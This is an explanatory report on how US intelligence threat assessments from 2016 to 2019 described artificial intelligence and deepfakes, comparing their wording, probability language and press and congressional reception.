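# Artificial intelligence in the US intelligence community's annual threat assessments before 2023

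## What the threat assessments are, and what the 2016 edition said about AI

Every year the US Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, gives Congress an unclassified document about threats to the United States. Its title was Worldwide Threat Assessment through 2019 and has been Annual Threat Assessment since 2021. It covers terrorism, nuclear weapons, espionage, organized crime, disease and the world economy, then dozens of individual countries. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a fairly recent addition. AI refers to computer systems that do things people need intelligence to do, such as recognizing speech or planning a route. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a system learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer.

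Through 2019 the assessment took the form of a statement for the record, which is written testimony that a witness submits to a congressional committee. The director presents it, but its judgements are those of the whole intelligence community, meaning the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the government's other intelligence agencies. In *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community*, James Clapper, the director in 2016, described the text as reflecting the agencies' "collective insights" (Clapper, 2016).

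Clapper presented that edition twice on 9 February 2016, to the Senate Armed Services Committee in the morning and to the Senate's intelligence committee in the afternoon. The heads of the CIA, the FBI, the NSA and the DIA joined him at the second hearing, according to its printed record, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Current and Projected National Security Threats to the United States* (2017). The chairman, Richard Burr, asked senators to hold any question unsuited to an open session until a classified hearing two days later.

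On the day of the hearings, the security technologist Bruce Schneier described the public assessment as a summary of a much longer classified document (Schneier, *The 2016 National Threat Assessment*, 2016). Two years earlier, Clapper had referred senators to the classified version for a full review of the threats. At that hearing, the committee's chairman, Dianne Feinstein, said that Clapper had already covered the secret matters in a closed session two weeks before, and that the open hearing was meant to give the public a better sense of the agencies' views (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Open Hearing*, 2015). So if a public assessment doesn't mention, for example, a foreign military AI program, that is weak evidence about what the agencies knew.

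John McCain opened the 2016 session of the Senate Armed Services Committee by describing the testimony as part of the committee's oversight of the president's defense budget request. Schneier saw the document as Clapper's chance to set priorities and prepare Congress for budget requests. This gives the agencies a reason to present some threats to Congress and leave others out, though it doesn't make their judgements wrong. Congress did not legally require the assessment to be published until its intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2021.

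### How to read the wording

Some ordinary words in these documents have fixed meanings. "We assess" marks an analyst's judgement rather than an established fact. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, the agencies' common standard for analysis, "probably" and "likely" mean a 55 to 80 percent chance, "almost certainly" means 95 to 99 percent, and "remote" means 1 to 5 percent. Clapper used "remote" in 2013 for the chance of a major cyberattack on American infrastructure within two years. GBH's *Is All the Talk About Cyberwarfare Just Hype* (2013) noted how careful that wording was. "Might", "could" and "perhaps" are not on the scale and mean only that the agencies consider something possible.

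Because the assessment presents a single view for every agency, it also hides disagreement among them. If the NSA worried about AI far more than the DIA did in 2016, readers couldn't tell from the public text.

The 2016 introduction says that the order of the chapters "does not necessarily indicate the relative importance" of the threats, a caution that the 2014 introduction lacks. Experienced readers mostly ignored it. Schneier quoted the sentence and replied that the order does show importance, pointing out that cyber threats had come first three years running. The law professor Jack Goldsmith had read the previous edition the same way: Goldsmith (2015), in *DNI's 2015 Worldwide Threat Assessment*, put "cyber" at the top of an implicit hierarchy. Burr also remarked to Clapper that cyber and technology headed the list. These readers are probably right about the order of whole chapters, but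 it is much less clear that the order of paragraphs within a chapter means anything.

### Comparing one year with another

The editions vary a good deal in length and layout, so this report compares their AI passages using the same measures each year. An AI passage consists of the sentences that mention AI, machine learning or deepfakes (false but convincing images, audio or video made with machine learning), plus the rest of any paragraph devoted to them. The measures are the passage's length in words, its chapter, the countries named in connection with AI, and its claims.

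Word counts are a crude measure, because a shorter document has less room for every topic, and one sentence naming China as a rival in AI can matter more to Congress than a paragraph of general worries. The chapter in which AI appears and the countries named are often more informative, since they show what kind of problem the agencies considered AI to be and whose AI they had in mind.

### The AI passage of 2016

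The main passage on AI in the 2016 assessment is 204 words long, or 207 with its heading. It appears in the first chapter, "Cyber and Technology", under a heading about the strategic outlook. That section also covers the Internet of Things (everyday devices with network connections), foreign data science, and augmented and virtual reality, but AI gets more words than those three combined. A 22-word sentence later in the chapter also mentions AI.

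Clapper begins with a distinction. "Narrow AI" systems carry out specialized tasks, and speech recognition is the example. "General AI" systems aim to "replicate many aspects of human cognition", and these are "perhaps still decades away". Then comes a list of five implications of wider use:

- more vulnerability to cyberattack
- difficulty in working out who carried out an attack
- help for foreign countries in advancing their weapons and intelligence systems
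- accidents, with disputes over liability
- unemployment

A later edition reused this list. Clapper ends the first paragraph by judging that the United States leads AI research globally, while research by foreign states is growing. He does not name those states. A few pages later, he names Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as leading cyber threats, but does not mention AI there.

Clapper argues in the second paragraph that handing decisions over to automated systems creates new openings for cyberattacks and for influence operations, which are covert or deceptive efforts by a state to shape opinion or decisions in another country. His example is the stock market, where false data and unexpected behavior by algorithms had already caused large swings because so much trading was automated. He gives no dates, but two well-known episodes fit his description. In April 2013, hackers took over the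 Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House, and American share prices dropped sharply for a few minutes before recovering. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, nobody had planted a false story, but automated selling helped drive down prices, which recovered within the hour.

The hoax shows why this kind of weakness is hard to defend against. Without breaking into any trading program, the attackers changed something that the programs read, and the programs responded as designed. Clapper generalizes from this to AI systems as a class, which he says are open to "disruptive and deceptive tactics" that people might struggle to foresee or to understand quickly. He suggests that misleading such systems might open a way to damage critical infrastructure or national security networks. He also acknowledges some benefits, namely efficiency in industry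 and national security and better automated defense of computer networks.

The additional sentence comes under the heading "Integrity", meaning the accuracy and reliability of data. Clapper writes that future cyber operations will "almost certainly" put more emphasis on altering data, and that wider use of AI and connected devices in places such as public utilities and health care will make the effects worse. The reasoning seems to be that a falsified reading does more harm when a machine acts on it before a person checks it.

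In the 2016 assessment, the danger was mainly the weakness of AI systems that Americans themselves relied on. Of the five implications, only the third is plainly about a foreign government using AI. The second might be partly about that, if attackers use AI to cover their tracks. Accidents, liability and unemployment can all arise without an adversary. In the assessment's preceding paragraph, on the Internet of Things, Clapper describes intelligence services using connected devices to track people and pick targets for recruitment. He gives no comparable description of an adversary using AI.

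It is also hard to tell how confident the agencies were about any of this, because the AI paragraphs use "perhaps" and "might" but never "we assess" or "probably". Clapper uses the formal vocabulary freely elsewhere in the same chapter. In the strategic outlook, he uses a word from the probability scale for only one of the four technologies, augmented and virtual reality, whose adoption would "probably" accelerate in 2016.

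At the hearings, Clapper reduced the discussion of AI to one sentence. Intelligence Community News' *DNI Clapper presents IC Worldwide Threat Assessment* shows that he told the intelligence committee AI would let computers make "autonomous decisions about data and physical systems" and could disrupt labor markets. It also shows that he had said the same to the Armed Services Committee that morning. He left out deception, the main theme of the written passage, but kept unemployment, the last item on the written list.

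### "Perhaps still decades away"

This is the passage's only forecast of how capable AI itself would become. Taken literally, it puts general AI no earlier than about 2036, which was an ordinary view at the time. Later in 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers, whose combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, or by about 2061. In a larger survey that Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, the date for a 50% chance was 2047.

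Whether Clapper's forecast has held up depends mostly on how general AI is defined. "Many aspects of human cognition" is a much lower bar than every task. A single AI model in 2026 can hold a conversation, write software, interpret pictures and do mathematics. On a loose reading, that already meets the definition, which would make "decades" too long. If general AI means matching people at everything, the forecast could still turn out right.

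### Whether 2016 was the first mention

The global chapters of the 2014 assessment, reprinted in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Current and Future Worldwide Threats* (2015), do not mention AI. The assessment's example of an emerging technology was three-dimensional printing, which the agencies thought might transform manufacturing and perhaps parts of the criminal economy. The passage closest to the later one on AI is a paragraph on "smart objects", which makes a similar argument that people come to depend on complex connected systems whose security nobody can guarantee.

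The evidence for 2015 is thinner. Clapper's opening statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee that February doesn't mention AI. In it, he predicted that cyber operations would increasingly alter information instead of deleting it or blocking access to it. Just Security's *Cybersecurity U.S. Intelligence Community's 2015 Worldwide Threat Assessment* (2015) highlighted the same concern in the written text, along with an effort to play down talk of a "Cyber Armageddon" and repeated references to the role of private companies. AI was not among the issues it highlighted.

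The global chapters of the 2014 assessment did not mention AI, and the 2016 edition gave it its own heading, though the written 2015 edition or one from before 2014 may have mentioned it in passing. The agencies were already worried about tampering with data and dependence on insecure devices. In 2016 they applied both worries to AI and widened the chapter's title from "Cyber" to "Cyber and Technology".

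### How people received it

The passage got some attention, but little of it dealt with the argument about deception. The Hill's *Intelligence chief warns of threats from AI* previewed the testimony and quoted the list of implications in full. It set Clapper's concerns beside a 2015 open letter in which Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and others called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The pairing is understandable but a little misleading, because the letter was about a military arms race in AI, while Clapper's passage has only half a clause on foreign weapons and doesn't mention autonomous ones.

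The Next Web's *Home thermostats, robots and VR are now apparently as dangerous as nukes* (2016) treated the whole chapter as faintly comic and teased Clapper for including foreign data science. The joke depends on treating everything in the document as equally grave, which the agencies never claimed. But the article did pick up the central point about AI, that someone might disrupt or deceive these systems without people being able to tell what had happened.

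Schneier wrote that the appearance of AI and the Internet of Things was "no surprise", given what other officials had been saying recently. He added no other comment of his own on AI, and spent more of the post on Russia, China and Clapper's line about new opportunities for America's own intelligence collectors.

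## 2017 and 2018: AI becomes something adversaries use

Clapper left office in January 2017. Daniel Coats, a former Republican senator from Indiana, took over that March and presented the 2017, 2018 and 2019 assessments. The *Worldwide Threat Assessment* of May 2017 split the old "Cyber and Technology" chapter in two. Cyber threats still came first, followed by a new chapter, "Emerging and Disruptive Technologies", which covered AI, genome editing, the Internet of Things and semiconductors (computer chips).

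AI gets a 145-word subsection, more than any of the other three technologies, and a 22-word sentence in the chapter's introduction. The total of 167 words is about a quarter less than in 2016, when technology did not yet have its own chapter.

### The 2017 subsection

Coats starts with a surge of commercial and government research, then lists what had drawn the world's attention to AI: semi-autonomous cars, personal assistants on phones and other devices, and an AI system's victory over "the world champion" at the board game Go. The system must be AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, which beat the South Korean player Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. (Lee had won many international titles, but "the world champion" is a simplification. Unofficial rankings put Ke Jie of China first, and Ke lost the opening game of a match against AlphaGo on 23 May 2017, the date on Coats's statement.)

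Coats also says that companies around the world were investing in AI for marketing, crime detection, health and autonomous vehicles. He then repeats, word for word, a sentence from 2016 about America's global lead in AI research and the growth of research by foreign states. In a new sentence, he adds that foreign governments mention AI in their science and technology strategies or have planned specific efforts to improve their AI. Coats doesn't name these governments. Canada had announced a national AI strategy in March 2017, a month before the agencies' cutoff date for information, so "foreign governments" included at least one close ally.

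Coats leaves out most of what Clapper wrote about AI in 2016, including the distinction between narrow and general AI, the forecast that general AI was perhaps decades away, and the paragraph on how attackers might deceive automated systems. The agencies had mostly moved that last concern to the cyber chapter, where Coats warns that Americans keep handing decisions, sensing and authentication to "potentially vulnerable automated systems", and that this makes the consequences of an attack worse. He doesn't mention AI there, so a reader who looked only for AI would wrongly conclude that the agencies had dropped the concern.

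### The same list with a new subject

Coats did keep the list of five implications. The table compares his version with the 2016 wording, as the Senate Intelligence Committee printed it.

| | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| What has these implications | "broader AI deployment" | "our adversaries' abilities to use AI" |
| Cyberattack | "increased vulnerability to cyberattack" | "an increased vulnerability to cyber attack" |
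| Attribution (working out who attacked) | "difficulty in ascertaining attribution" | unchanged |
| Foreign capabilities | "facilitation of advances in foreign weapon and intelligence systems" | unchanged |
| Accidents | "the risk of accidents and related liability issues" | unchanged |
| Jobs | "unemployment" | unchanged |

Coats also calls the implications "potentially profound and broad", which Clapper had not.

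The new subject changes what several of the items mean. In 2016, "increased vulnerability to cyberattack" followed from Americans and everyone else relying more on AI, which gave attackers more targets. In 2017, the same words must mean that adversaries will use AI to attack. Both claims are reasonable, but they call for different responses. The United States could reduce the 2016 risk by building its own systems more carefully or keeping AI out of sensitive places. Those measures would do little about an adversary's AI. The options there are stronger defenses or some way of slowing the adversary down.

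The items on attribution and foreign weapons fit the new subject, arguably better than they fit the old one, but the items on accidents and unemployment don't. If a semi-autonomous car hits someone in Arizona, for example, liability is a question for courts and insurers and has very little to do with whether Russia can use AI. One could stretch the point about accidents to cover a foreign autonomous weapon that malfunctions and starts an unwanted fight, but "related liability issues" would be an odd phrase for that. American workers lose jobs to AI mainly because their own employers automate. An adversary's AI could eliminate American jobs indirectly if its companies used AI to undercut American ones, but Coats doesn't make that argument.

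The drafters most likely kept the 2016 list and wrote a new lead-in for it. They also changed the order. In 2016 the list came before the sentence on foreign research, but in 2017 it came after two sentences about foreign governments, so "adversaries" may have seemed the natural way to continue. The 2017 list is therefore weak evidence that the agencies had newly analyzed how adversaries would use AI.

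The shift towards adversaries was probably still deliberate, because it appears twice. According to the sentence in the chapter's introduction, which has no counterpart in 2016, AI brings economic benefits, but the same advances also "enable new military capabilities for our adversaries".

Coats gives no example of an adversary using AI, and the subsection contains neither "we assess" nor any word from the agencies' probability scale. In the paragraph on the Internet of Things, by contrast, Coats reports that attackers have already used connected devices to flood networks with traffic, assesses that they will continue, and judges that states will "likely" use such devices in intelligence operations.

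### China appears under semiconductors

The AI subsection doesn't name a rival country, but in the semiconductor paragraph of the same chapter, Coats writes that China is trying to depend less on foreign chips by buying and merging with other companies. He attributes this to "Western experts and business analysts" rather than to the agencies' own reporting.

So the drafters were willing to name China in a chapter about technology, and they could rely on public sources to do it. They could have done the same for AI, since Chinese AI research was publicly known in early 2017. Perhaps they hadn't yet agreed on a judgement about China's AI, or didn't think one belonged in the public text.

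SecurityWeek's *AI, IoT and Fake News Highlighted as On-going Cyber Threats* covered the version of the statement that went to the Senate's intelligence committee the same month. The headline calls AI an ongoing cyber threat, but Coats didn't put AI in the cyber chapter. The mistake is understandable because two of the five implications are about cyberattacks, but Coats presents AI as an emerging technology whose effects are mostly still to come.

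### Two announcements between the assessments

In July 2017, two months after Coats's statement, China's State Council published a national plan for AI. The plan aimed for China to keep pace with the world's leaders by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025, and be the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. It projected a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time) in 2030, and called for closer ties between civilian and military AI work.

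In a televised talk to Russian schoolchildren on 1 September, Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, a remark that was widely quoted. He also said that it would be undesirable for anyone to monopolize the field, and that Russia would share its knowledge if it took the lead.

China's plan came from the top of its government and included dates and sums of money, while Putin's remark committed Russia to nothing, and Russia had no national AI strategy until October 2019. But both were public and widely reported, and both were directly relevant to what Coats had written in May about foreign governments planning to improve their AI. Anyone who read the May text that autumn would reasonably have expected the next edition to name at least China.

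### The 2018 passage

Coats presented the next assessment on 13 February 2018. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing on Worldwide Threats* (2018) records that he was accompanied by the heads of the CIA, the NSA, the DIA, the FBI and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite images.

The main AI passage in Coats's 2018 statement is a single 88-word bullet point on page 12 of 28. A later bullet on communications technology has a 24-word sentence that lists AI and big data for predictive analysis alongside 5G wireless networks. Together they total 112 words, half the 2016 total. The chapter that contains them, "Emerging and Disruptive Technology", is the fifth of ten on global threats, after cyber, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism and counterintelligence. That is three places lower than the year before, which suggests a lower priority if the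 chapter order is a ranking. The main AI bullet is the first and longest of the chapter's four.

In 2018, Coats defined AI, which the 2017 subsection had not done. He described it as the field of computer science that covers systems seeking to "imitate aspects of human cognition" by learning and by making decisions from accumulated knowledge. Clapper had used very similar words in 2016, but only for general AI. Coats applied them to the whole field, so his definition did not distinguish a speech recognizer from a machine with broad human abilities. It did put learning at the center, as AI research did at the time, and his passage was the first of the three on AI to use the term "machine learning".

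The bullet's central judgement is that the spread of AI is "likely to prompt new national security concerns". This is the first AI subsection or bullet to apply a word from the agencies' probability scale to AI's effects, but the claim is so broad that it could hardly turn out false. In the same chapter, Coats is "almost certain" that state and nonstate actors will use advanced manufacturing, particularly 3D printing, in ways contrary to American interests. Taken literally, these terms mean that the agencies were more confident about this misuse than about AI causing any new security concern.

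Coats illustrates the concern with existing machine learning, which could automate laborious work "such as satellite imagery analysis and cyber defense". American agencies do both and wanted to automate both, so the examples make more sense as a point about lost American advantages than as threats in themselves. A country without thousands of trained image analysts could never watch every American airbase, but it wouldn't need them if software could count the aircraft. A country that automates its network defense also becomes harder for the NSA to spy on. Coats doesn't spell out either step, so this reading is an inference.

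The 2018 assessment moves jobs to a separate sentence, which lists them and privacy, a new item, as "socioeconomic challenges" that more capable AI tools are likely to bring. That sentence doesn't mention adversaries, which fixes the mismatch in the 2017 list. Coats also gives a reason for including jobs in a threat assessment when he writes in the foreword that slow growth and "technology-induced disruptions in job markets" are fueling populism and nationalism, which add to tension between countries. The assessment drops accidents and liability, along with the sentence on America's lead in AI research that had appeared in identical words two years running.

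The chapter opens with a warning from the agencies that technology is likely to develop faster than the rules for it, which could produce international norms that the United States dislikes and make technological surprises more likely. The examples are biotechnology and communications. The warning covers AI only as one of the communications technologies in the later bullet, or as a new technology in general. An actual case soon supported the biotechnology example. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins, to widespread condemnation.

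### Whether the 2018 text ties AI to China or Russia

Coats does not connect AI with China or Russia anywhere in the 2018 document. The two countries come up constantly in other connections:

- The cyber chapter ranks them with Iran and North Korea as the greatest cyber threats.
- The section on influence campaigns expects Russia to use propaganda, social media and false personas, without any mention of AI.
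- The chapter on technology acquisition says that China has obtained proprietary technology and early-stage ideas through cyber means, but not which technologies.
- The regional chapters discuss China's territorial claims and its Belt and Road infrastructure program, and Russia's modernization of its nuclear and conventional forces.

The closest thing to a link is in the bullet on communications technology, which says that "aspiring suppliers around the world" will test American competitiveness. This probably refers mostly to Chinese equipment makers such as Huawei. At the February hearing, the agency heads advised Americans not to buy Huawei phones. But the bullet is about who sells the equipment.

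The 2018 edition is also much less direct than the 2017 one about AI as something an enemy might use. The opening paragraph of the 2018 chapter describes adversaries using new technology to build weapons that strike "farther, faster, and harder", but that sentence covers emerging technology as a whole, and the AI bullet doesn't mention adversaries.

Secrecy is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because one of the agencies went further in public three weeks later. Robert Ashley, the director of the DIA, submitted a separate statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 6 March. Ashley (2018), in *Worldwide Threat Assessment*, wrote that China and Russia present the greatest threat of developing new military capabilities with emerging technologies, and two paragraphs later listed AI among the technologies "enabling new defensive and offensive military capabilities". The sentence on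 AI still doesn't mention a country, so the reader has to infer the link to China and Russia. The DIA's main job is studying foreign militaries, which may be why its statement is more direct.

Ashley also gave more space in his statement to missiles and quantum technology than to AI. Senator Jack Reed followed up on Chinese spending on quantum computing at that day's hearing, the record of which was printed as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Worldwide Threats* (2019). Coats spoke at the hearing of a technological race with America's adversaries, and the written assessment used that wording about AI a year later.

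### "From an advantage to a worldwide threat"

Trade press coverage of the 2018 hearings was more dramatic. C4ISRNET's *How artificial intelligence went from an advantage to a worldwide threat* reported that military leaders were now "universally" presenting AI as a threat to American operations.

The article has decent evidence that what officials said aloud was changing. Robert Cardillo, the head of the NGA, told senators that capabilities America once held exclusively were now "more shared". Ashley said that near-peer competitors were investing in AI to make decisions faster. Michael Rogers, who ran the NSA, gave the most concrete account. He said that five or ten years earlier, he would look at a very large data set and think that no adversary could get anything useful out of it. Machine learning had since made such data worth stealing, he said, and he pointed to China as one of the countries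 going after it. Neither the 2017 nor the 2018 written assessment is as specific about how an adversary would benefit from AI.

The headline fits the written assessments much less well. They had never presented AI simply as an advantage, since Clapper's 2016 passage was mostly about its dangers. C4ISRNET quotes the 2018 text only once, and it uses that line, about satellite imagery and cyber defense, to illustrate an advantage of AI, which is that machines could help overworked American analysts. Cardillo's agency was aiming to automate 75 percent of its work, after an analyst had counted 25,000 buildings by hand. The Pentagon was buying AI too, and the four budget requests for 2019 that the article itemizes total about $148 million.

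Clapper listed automated network defense among the benefits of AI in 2016, but Coats used cyber defense to illustrate a security concern in 2018. This change is one detail that does support the headline.

Digital Watch's *AI featured in the annual threat assessment of the US intelligence community* stayed closer to the text, describing AI as one of several technologies that could raise security concerns. Rogers was similarly careful when senators asked about the danger of falling behind. He told the Armed Services Committee in late February that AI might give opponents better speed and knowledge than the United States had, but added, "I'm not arguing that's going to happen".

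## 2019: a global race, autonomous systems and deepfakes

In his third and last assessment, dated 29 January 2019, Coats discussed AI in two chapters. The chapter on emerging technologies, now the sixth of ten on global threats, had a 95-word subsection called "Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy". A new chapter on online influence operations and election interference, placed second, had a 39-word bullet point on deepfakes. Most of the material on AI was new. At 134 words, it was about a fifth longer than in 2018 but well short of the 226 words of 2016.

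### A race without named competitors

Coats writes that a "global race to develop artificial intelligence" is likely to speed up the development of highly capable systems built for particular applications, with consequences for national security. He doesn't say who is ahead. The 2016 and 2017 editions had said only that foreign research was growing. Calling it a race is a stronger claim, because it suggests that each competitor's progress pushes the others to go faster. Coats defines AI in nearly the same way as he did in 2018.

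In the AI subsection, Coats doesn't say who is competing either. But in the foreword he describes competition with China and Russia that "involves a race for technological and military superiority", and just above the AI subsection he names Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin among the leaders who see strong domestic science and technology as key to national power. The drafters fairly clearly had China and Russia in mind. Still, Coats lists the developers as academia, major companies and large government programs without giving their nationality, and in early 2019 many of the strongest were American.

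The phrase "application-specific", which means narrow AI in the terms of the 2016 assessment, proved less accurate. On 14 February, sixteen days after Coats's statement, the American company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained only to predict the next word in a text. It could also summarize, translate and answer questions without training for any of those tasks, though it did them rather badly. Such general-purpose models later became the center of the competition. Coats hadn't ruled that out, but a planner who relied on his text would have prepared for better image recognizers and route finders.

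He also claims that people are likely to trust AI-enhanced systems with "increasing levels of autonomy and decisionmaking". He expects economic, military, ethical and privacy challenges to follow, but doesn't explain any of them. His prediction about trust was fairly safe, and it was right. By 2026, programmers routinely let AI agents write and run software for long stretches without supervision.

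### When automated systems react to each other

Coats ends the subsection by warning that interactions between several advanced AI systems could produce unexpected outcomes and so increase the risk of "economic miscalculation or battlefield surprise". He gives no example of this risk, which the AI passages of the previous three years had not raised.

In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were using software to price their copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a biology textbook. The first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's, to be slightly cheaper. The second seller's program set its price at about 1.2706 times the first seller's, perhaps because the second seller didn't own a copy and planned to buy one from the first if an order came in.

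Each rule is sensible if the other seller's price doesn't change. Together, they multiply the price by 0.9983 × 1.2706, or about 1.268, every time both programs update. A book that starts at $100 costs $127 after one round, about $1,080 after ten, and more than $23 million after 52. The actual price peaked at $23,698,655.93.

Neither program had malfunctioned, and nobody had attacked them. The fault came from how the two programs interacted, so neither seller could have found it by testing one program alone. Something similar could happen between two navies whose patrol drones move closer whenever the other side's drones do. If one drone drifted off course, the other side's drones would respond, and within minutes the commanders could face a confrontation that nobody ordered. A real navy probably wouldn't use such a crude rule, but if a system has learned its behavior from data, its operators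 may not know exactly what rule it follows, and they can't test it against a rival's secret system.

The 2019 risk from interacting systems doesn't need an attacker, whereas Clapper's 2016 warning about automated trading was mainly about people deceiving the machines. The agencies also committed to this risk less firmly than to the other two claims in the subsection. Coats uses "likely" for the race and for autonomy, but only "could" for interacting systems.

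### The shrinking American lead

Coats opens the chapter by stating that, for 2019 and beyond, the innovations behind military and economic competitiveness "will increasingly originate outside the United States". He gives three reasons: the overall American lead in science and technology is shrinking, the gap between commercial and military technology is disappearing, and foreign actors are working harder to acquire talent, companies, data and intellectual property, legally or illegally.

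The second reason probably matters most for AI. If the best technology is in a defense laboratory, a rival has to steal it or spend years catching up, but a rival may be able to buy or copy a commercial product, or hire the people who made it. AI research in 2019 was mostly commercial, and much of it was openly published.

Coats again left out the sentence on America's lead in AI research that he had dropped in 2018. A reader can infer from the chapter that the lead in AI in particular was shrinking, but the agencies didn't state that judgement.

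Speakers were more direct at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's hearing the same day. Mark Warner, the committee's vice chairman, said that China was trying to catch up with and surpass the United States, especially in areas such as AI and machine learning. Coats told the senators that adversaries were "investing heavily" in AI and three other technologies, though his written subsection on AI doesn't mention adversaries.

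### China, Russia and counterintelligence

The 2019 assessment comes closest to describing a named country's use of AI in its chapter on East Asia, where Coats writes that China is using facial recognition, biometrics and GPS tracking of vehicles to strengthen its monitoring and control of its own population. Modern facial recognition relies on machine learning, but Coats doesn't call it that, so the word count above doesn't include this sentence. He presents this surveillance as a sign of growing authoritarianism rather than a technological threat to Americans.

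The pages on Russia cover its nuclear forces, air defense and electronic warfare without mentioning AI. In the counterintelligence chapter, Coats writes only that "technological changes", along with political and social ones, will give foreign intelligence services more opportunities. The discussion was again more specific at the hearing, where Burr asked how worried the country should be about foreign adversaries getting data that feeds AI algorithms. Christopher Wray, the director of the FBI, replied in part that the more adversaries can exploit big data, the harder it is for American agencies to recruit and keep human sources. He didn't explain why, but it is probably because software can search travel, phone and hotel records for patterns that expose a secret meeting. Gina Haspel, the director of the CIA, agreed.

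### The sentence on deepfakes

In a one-sentence bullet on deepfakes, Coats writes that America's adversaries and competitors "probably will attempt to use deep fakes" or similar machine-learning technologies to make convincing but false image, audio and video files. The aim would be to "augment influence campaigns" against the United States and its allies and partners.

Coats words the prediction about deepfakes cautiously. He writes that adversaries will "probably" attempt to use them, but in the same chapter he says adversaries will "almost certainly" use online influence operations in general. He predicts only attempts, so the prediction could come true even if every attempt failed. "Augment" implies that deepfakes would add to existing campaigns. Coats gives no date and names no country in the sentence, although the chapter is largely about the 2020 elections and the three bullets before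 the sentence are about Russia, China and Iran.

Congress had been pressing for such an assessment. Senate intelligence committee members Warner and Marco Rubio had begun raising the alarm earlier in 2018, according to The Hill's *House lawmakers urge top intel official to probe national security threat*. On 13 September 2018, Representatives Adam Schiff and Stephanie Murphy, both Democrats, and Carlos Curbelo, a Republican, wrote to Coats. They feared that deepfakes could "undermine public trust in recorded images and videos" (quoted in Vanian, *U.S. Lawmakers Sound Alarm Over the Threat of 'Deep Fakes'*, 2018) and be used for blackmail (Nextgov, *Lawmakers Want the Intel Community's Plan for Dealing with Fake Videos*, 2018).

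The three asked about any foreign use of deepfakes against the United States so far, possible countermeasures, and which agencies were in charge of the problem. They wanted an answer by 14 December. An aide to Schiff told CyberScoop that the request was not tied to the November midterm elections, because a substantial review would take time (*Lawmakers ask intelligence community for 'deepfakes' assessment*, 2018).

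Coats's January statement used information available up to 17 January, about five weeks after that deadline. The letter may well have prompted the sentence on deepfakes, but the sentence doesn't answer any of those three questions.

### The hearings and the law

Senators at the January hearing were more worried about deepfakes than the sentence in the written assessment suggests. Angus King asked Wray whether the FBI would tell a candidate targeted by a foreign deepfake. Wray said the bureau had a protocol for notifying victims, which depended on whether the information was reliable, immediate and actionable enough. King replied that a warning a month after the election "doesn't do anybody any good".

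Ben Sasse asked whether the agencies could respond fast enough to a "catastrophic" deepfake attack on public trust or financial markets. Coats described a plan to transform the intelligence community by 2025, and Haspel praised the cooperation among the agencies, but neither said yes. Sasse told them to think about 2019, 2020 and 2021 as well, because deepfakes had become easy enough for many groups besides governments to make. Ashley, still the head of the DIA, said that good deepfakes require a lot of training data, which was a reason to protect data. He added that every deepfake has a flaw, "at least now they do".

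Schiff, by then the chairman of the House intelligence committee, held a hearing on deepfakes on 13 June. Schiff (2019), in *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"*, imagined a state-backed deepfake video of a candidate taking a bribe. He also warned of the "liar's dividend", which lets dishonest people dismiss genuine recordings once the public knows that recordings can be faked. A few weeks earlier, a doctored video of Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, had received millions of views in 48 hours. Schiff acknowledged that its makers had altered it crudely by hand, without AI.

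One witness, Watts (2019), questioned the focus on foreign governments. In *The National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"*, Watts expected Russia and China to use deepfakes and said China might outpace Russia. But Watts thought the greatest threat might come from wealthy individuals, companies, political groups and public relations firms inside the United States. The assessment was unlikely to make that point because its subject was foreign threats.

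In December, Congress made the 2018 request a legal requirement. The defense act for fiscal year 2020 requires a report on the foreign weaponization of deepfakes and sets up a prize competition for detection technology, according to WilmerHale's *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law* (2019). The U.S. Code's *Report on deepfake technology, foreign weaponization of deepfakes, and related notifications* gives the director 180 days from 20 December 2019, so the report was due on 17 June 2020. The report goes to the congressional intelligence committees, so the absence of deepfakes from a public assessment doesn't show that the agencies had stopped studying them.

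The director must also notify Congress of foreign campaigns that use such material against American elections. The section reproduced in FindLaw's *Report on deepfake technology, foreign weaponization of deepfakes* covers machine-generated text, which Coats had left out. But the duty applies only if the agencies can attribute the campaign to someone foreign, so a fake of unknown origin might do damage without the director having to notify Congress. Schiff had warned in June that attribution would be a constant challenge, because novices could use the same tools as intelligence services.

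### How the forecast turned out

Taken literally, the forecast came true in less than two years. In September 2020, Facebook removed accounts connected with Peace Data, a fake news site whose operators had links to Russia's Internet Research Agency, the company behind much of the social media campaign of 2016. Peace Data's invented editors had faces generated by machine learning. These faces fit Coats's wording because they were false images that added to an influence campaign, but they were very different from a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe.

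Nothing that dramatic played a significant part in the 2020 election. The ODNI published the intelligence community's assessment of foreign threats to that election in March 2021. The assessment's key judgements describe Russian proxies feeding misleading claims about Joe Biden to American media and officials, and a covert Iranian campaign to undercut Donald Trump, but don't mention deepfakes. One of Iran's best-known efforts didn't require machine learning. It used threatening emails forged to look as if they came from the Proud Boys, an American far-right group.

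On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers placed a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky on a Ukrainian television channel's website. In it, he appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. Edward Lucas, a writer on Russia quoted in Democracy Digest's *New intelligence strategy highlights threats to liberal democratic order*, had predicted that someone might use a deepfake "to issue an order to surrender".

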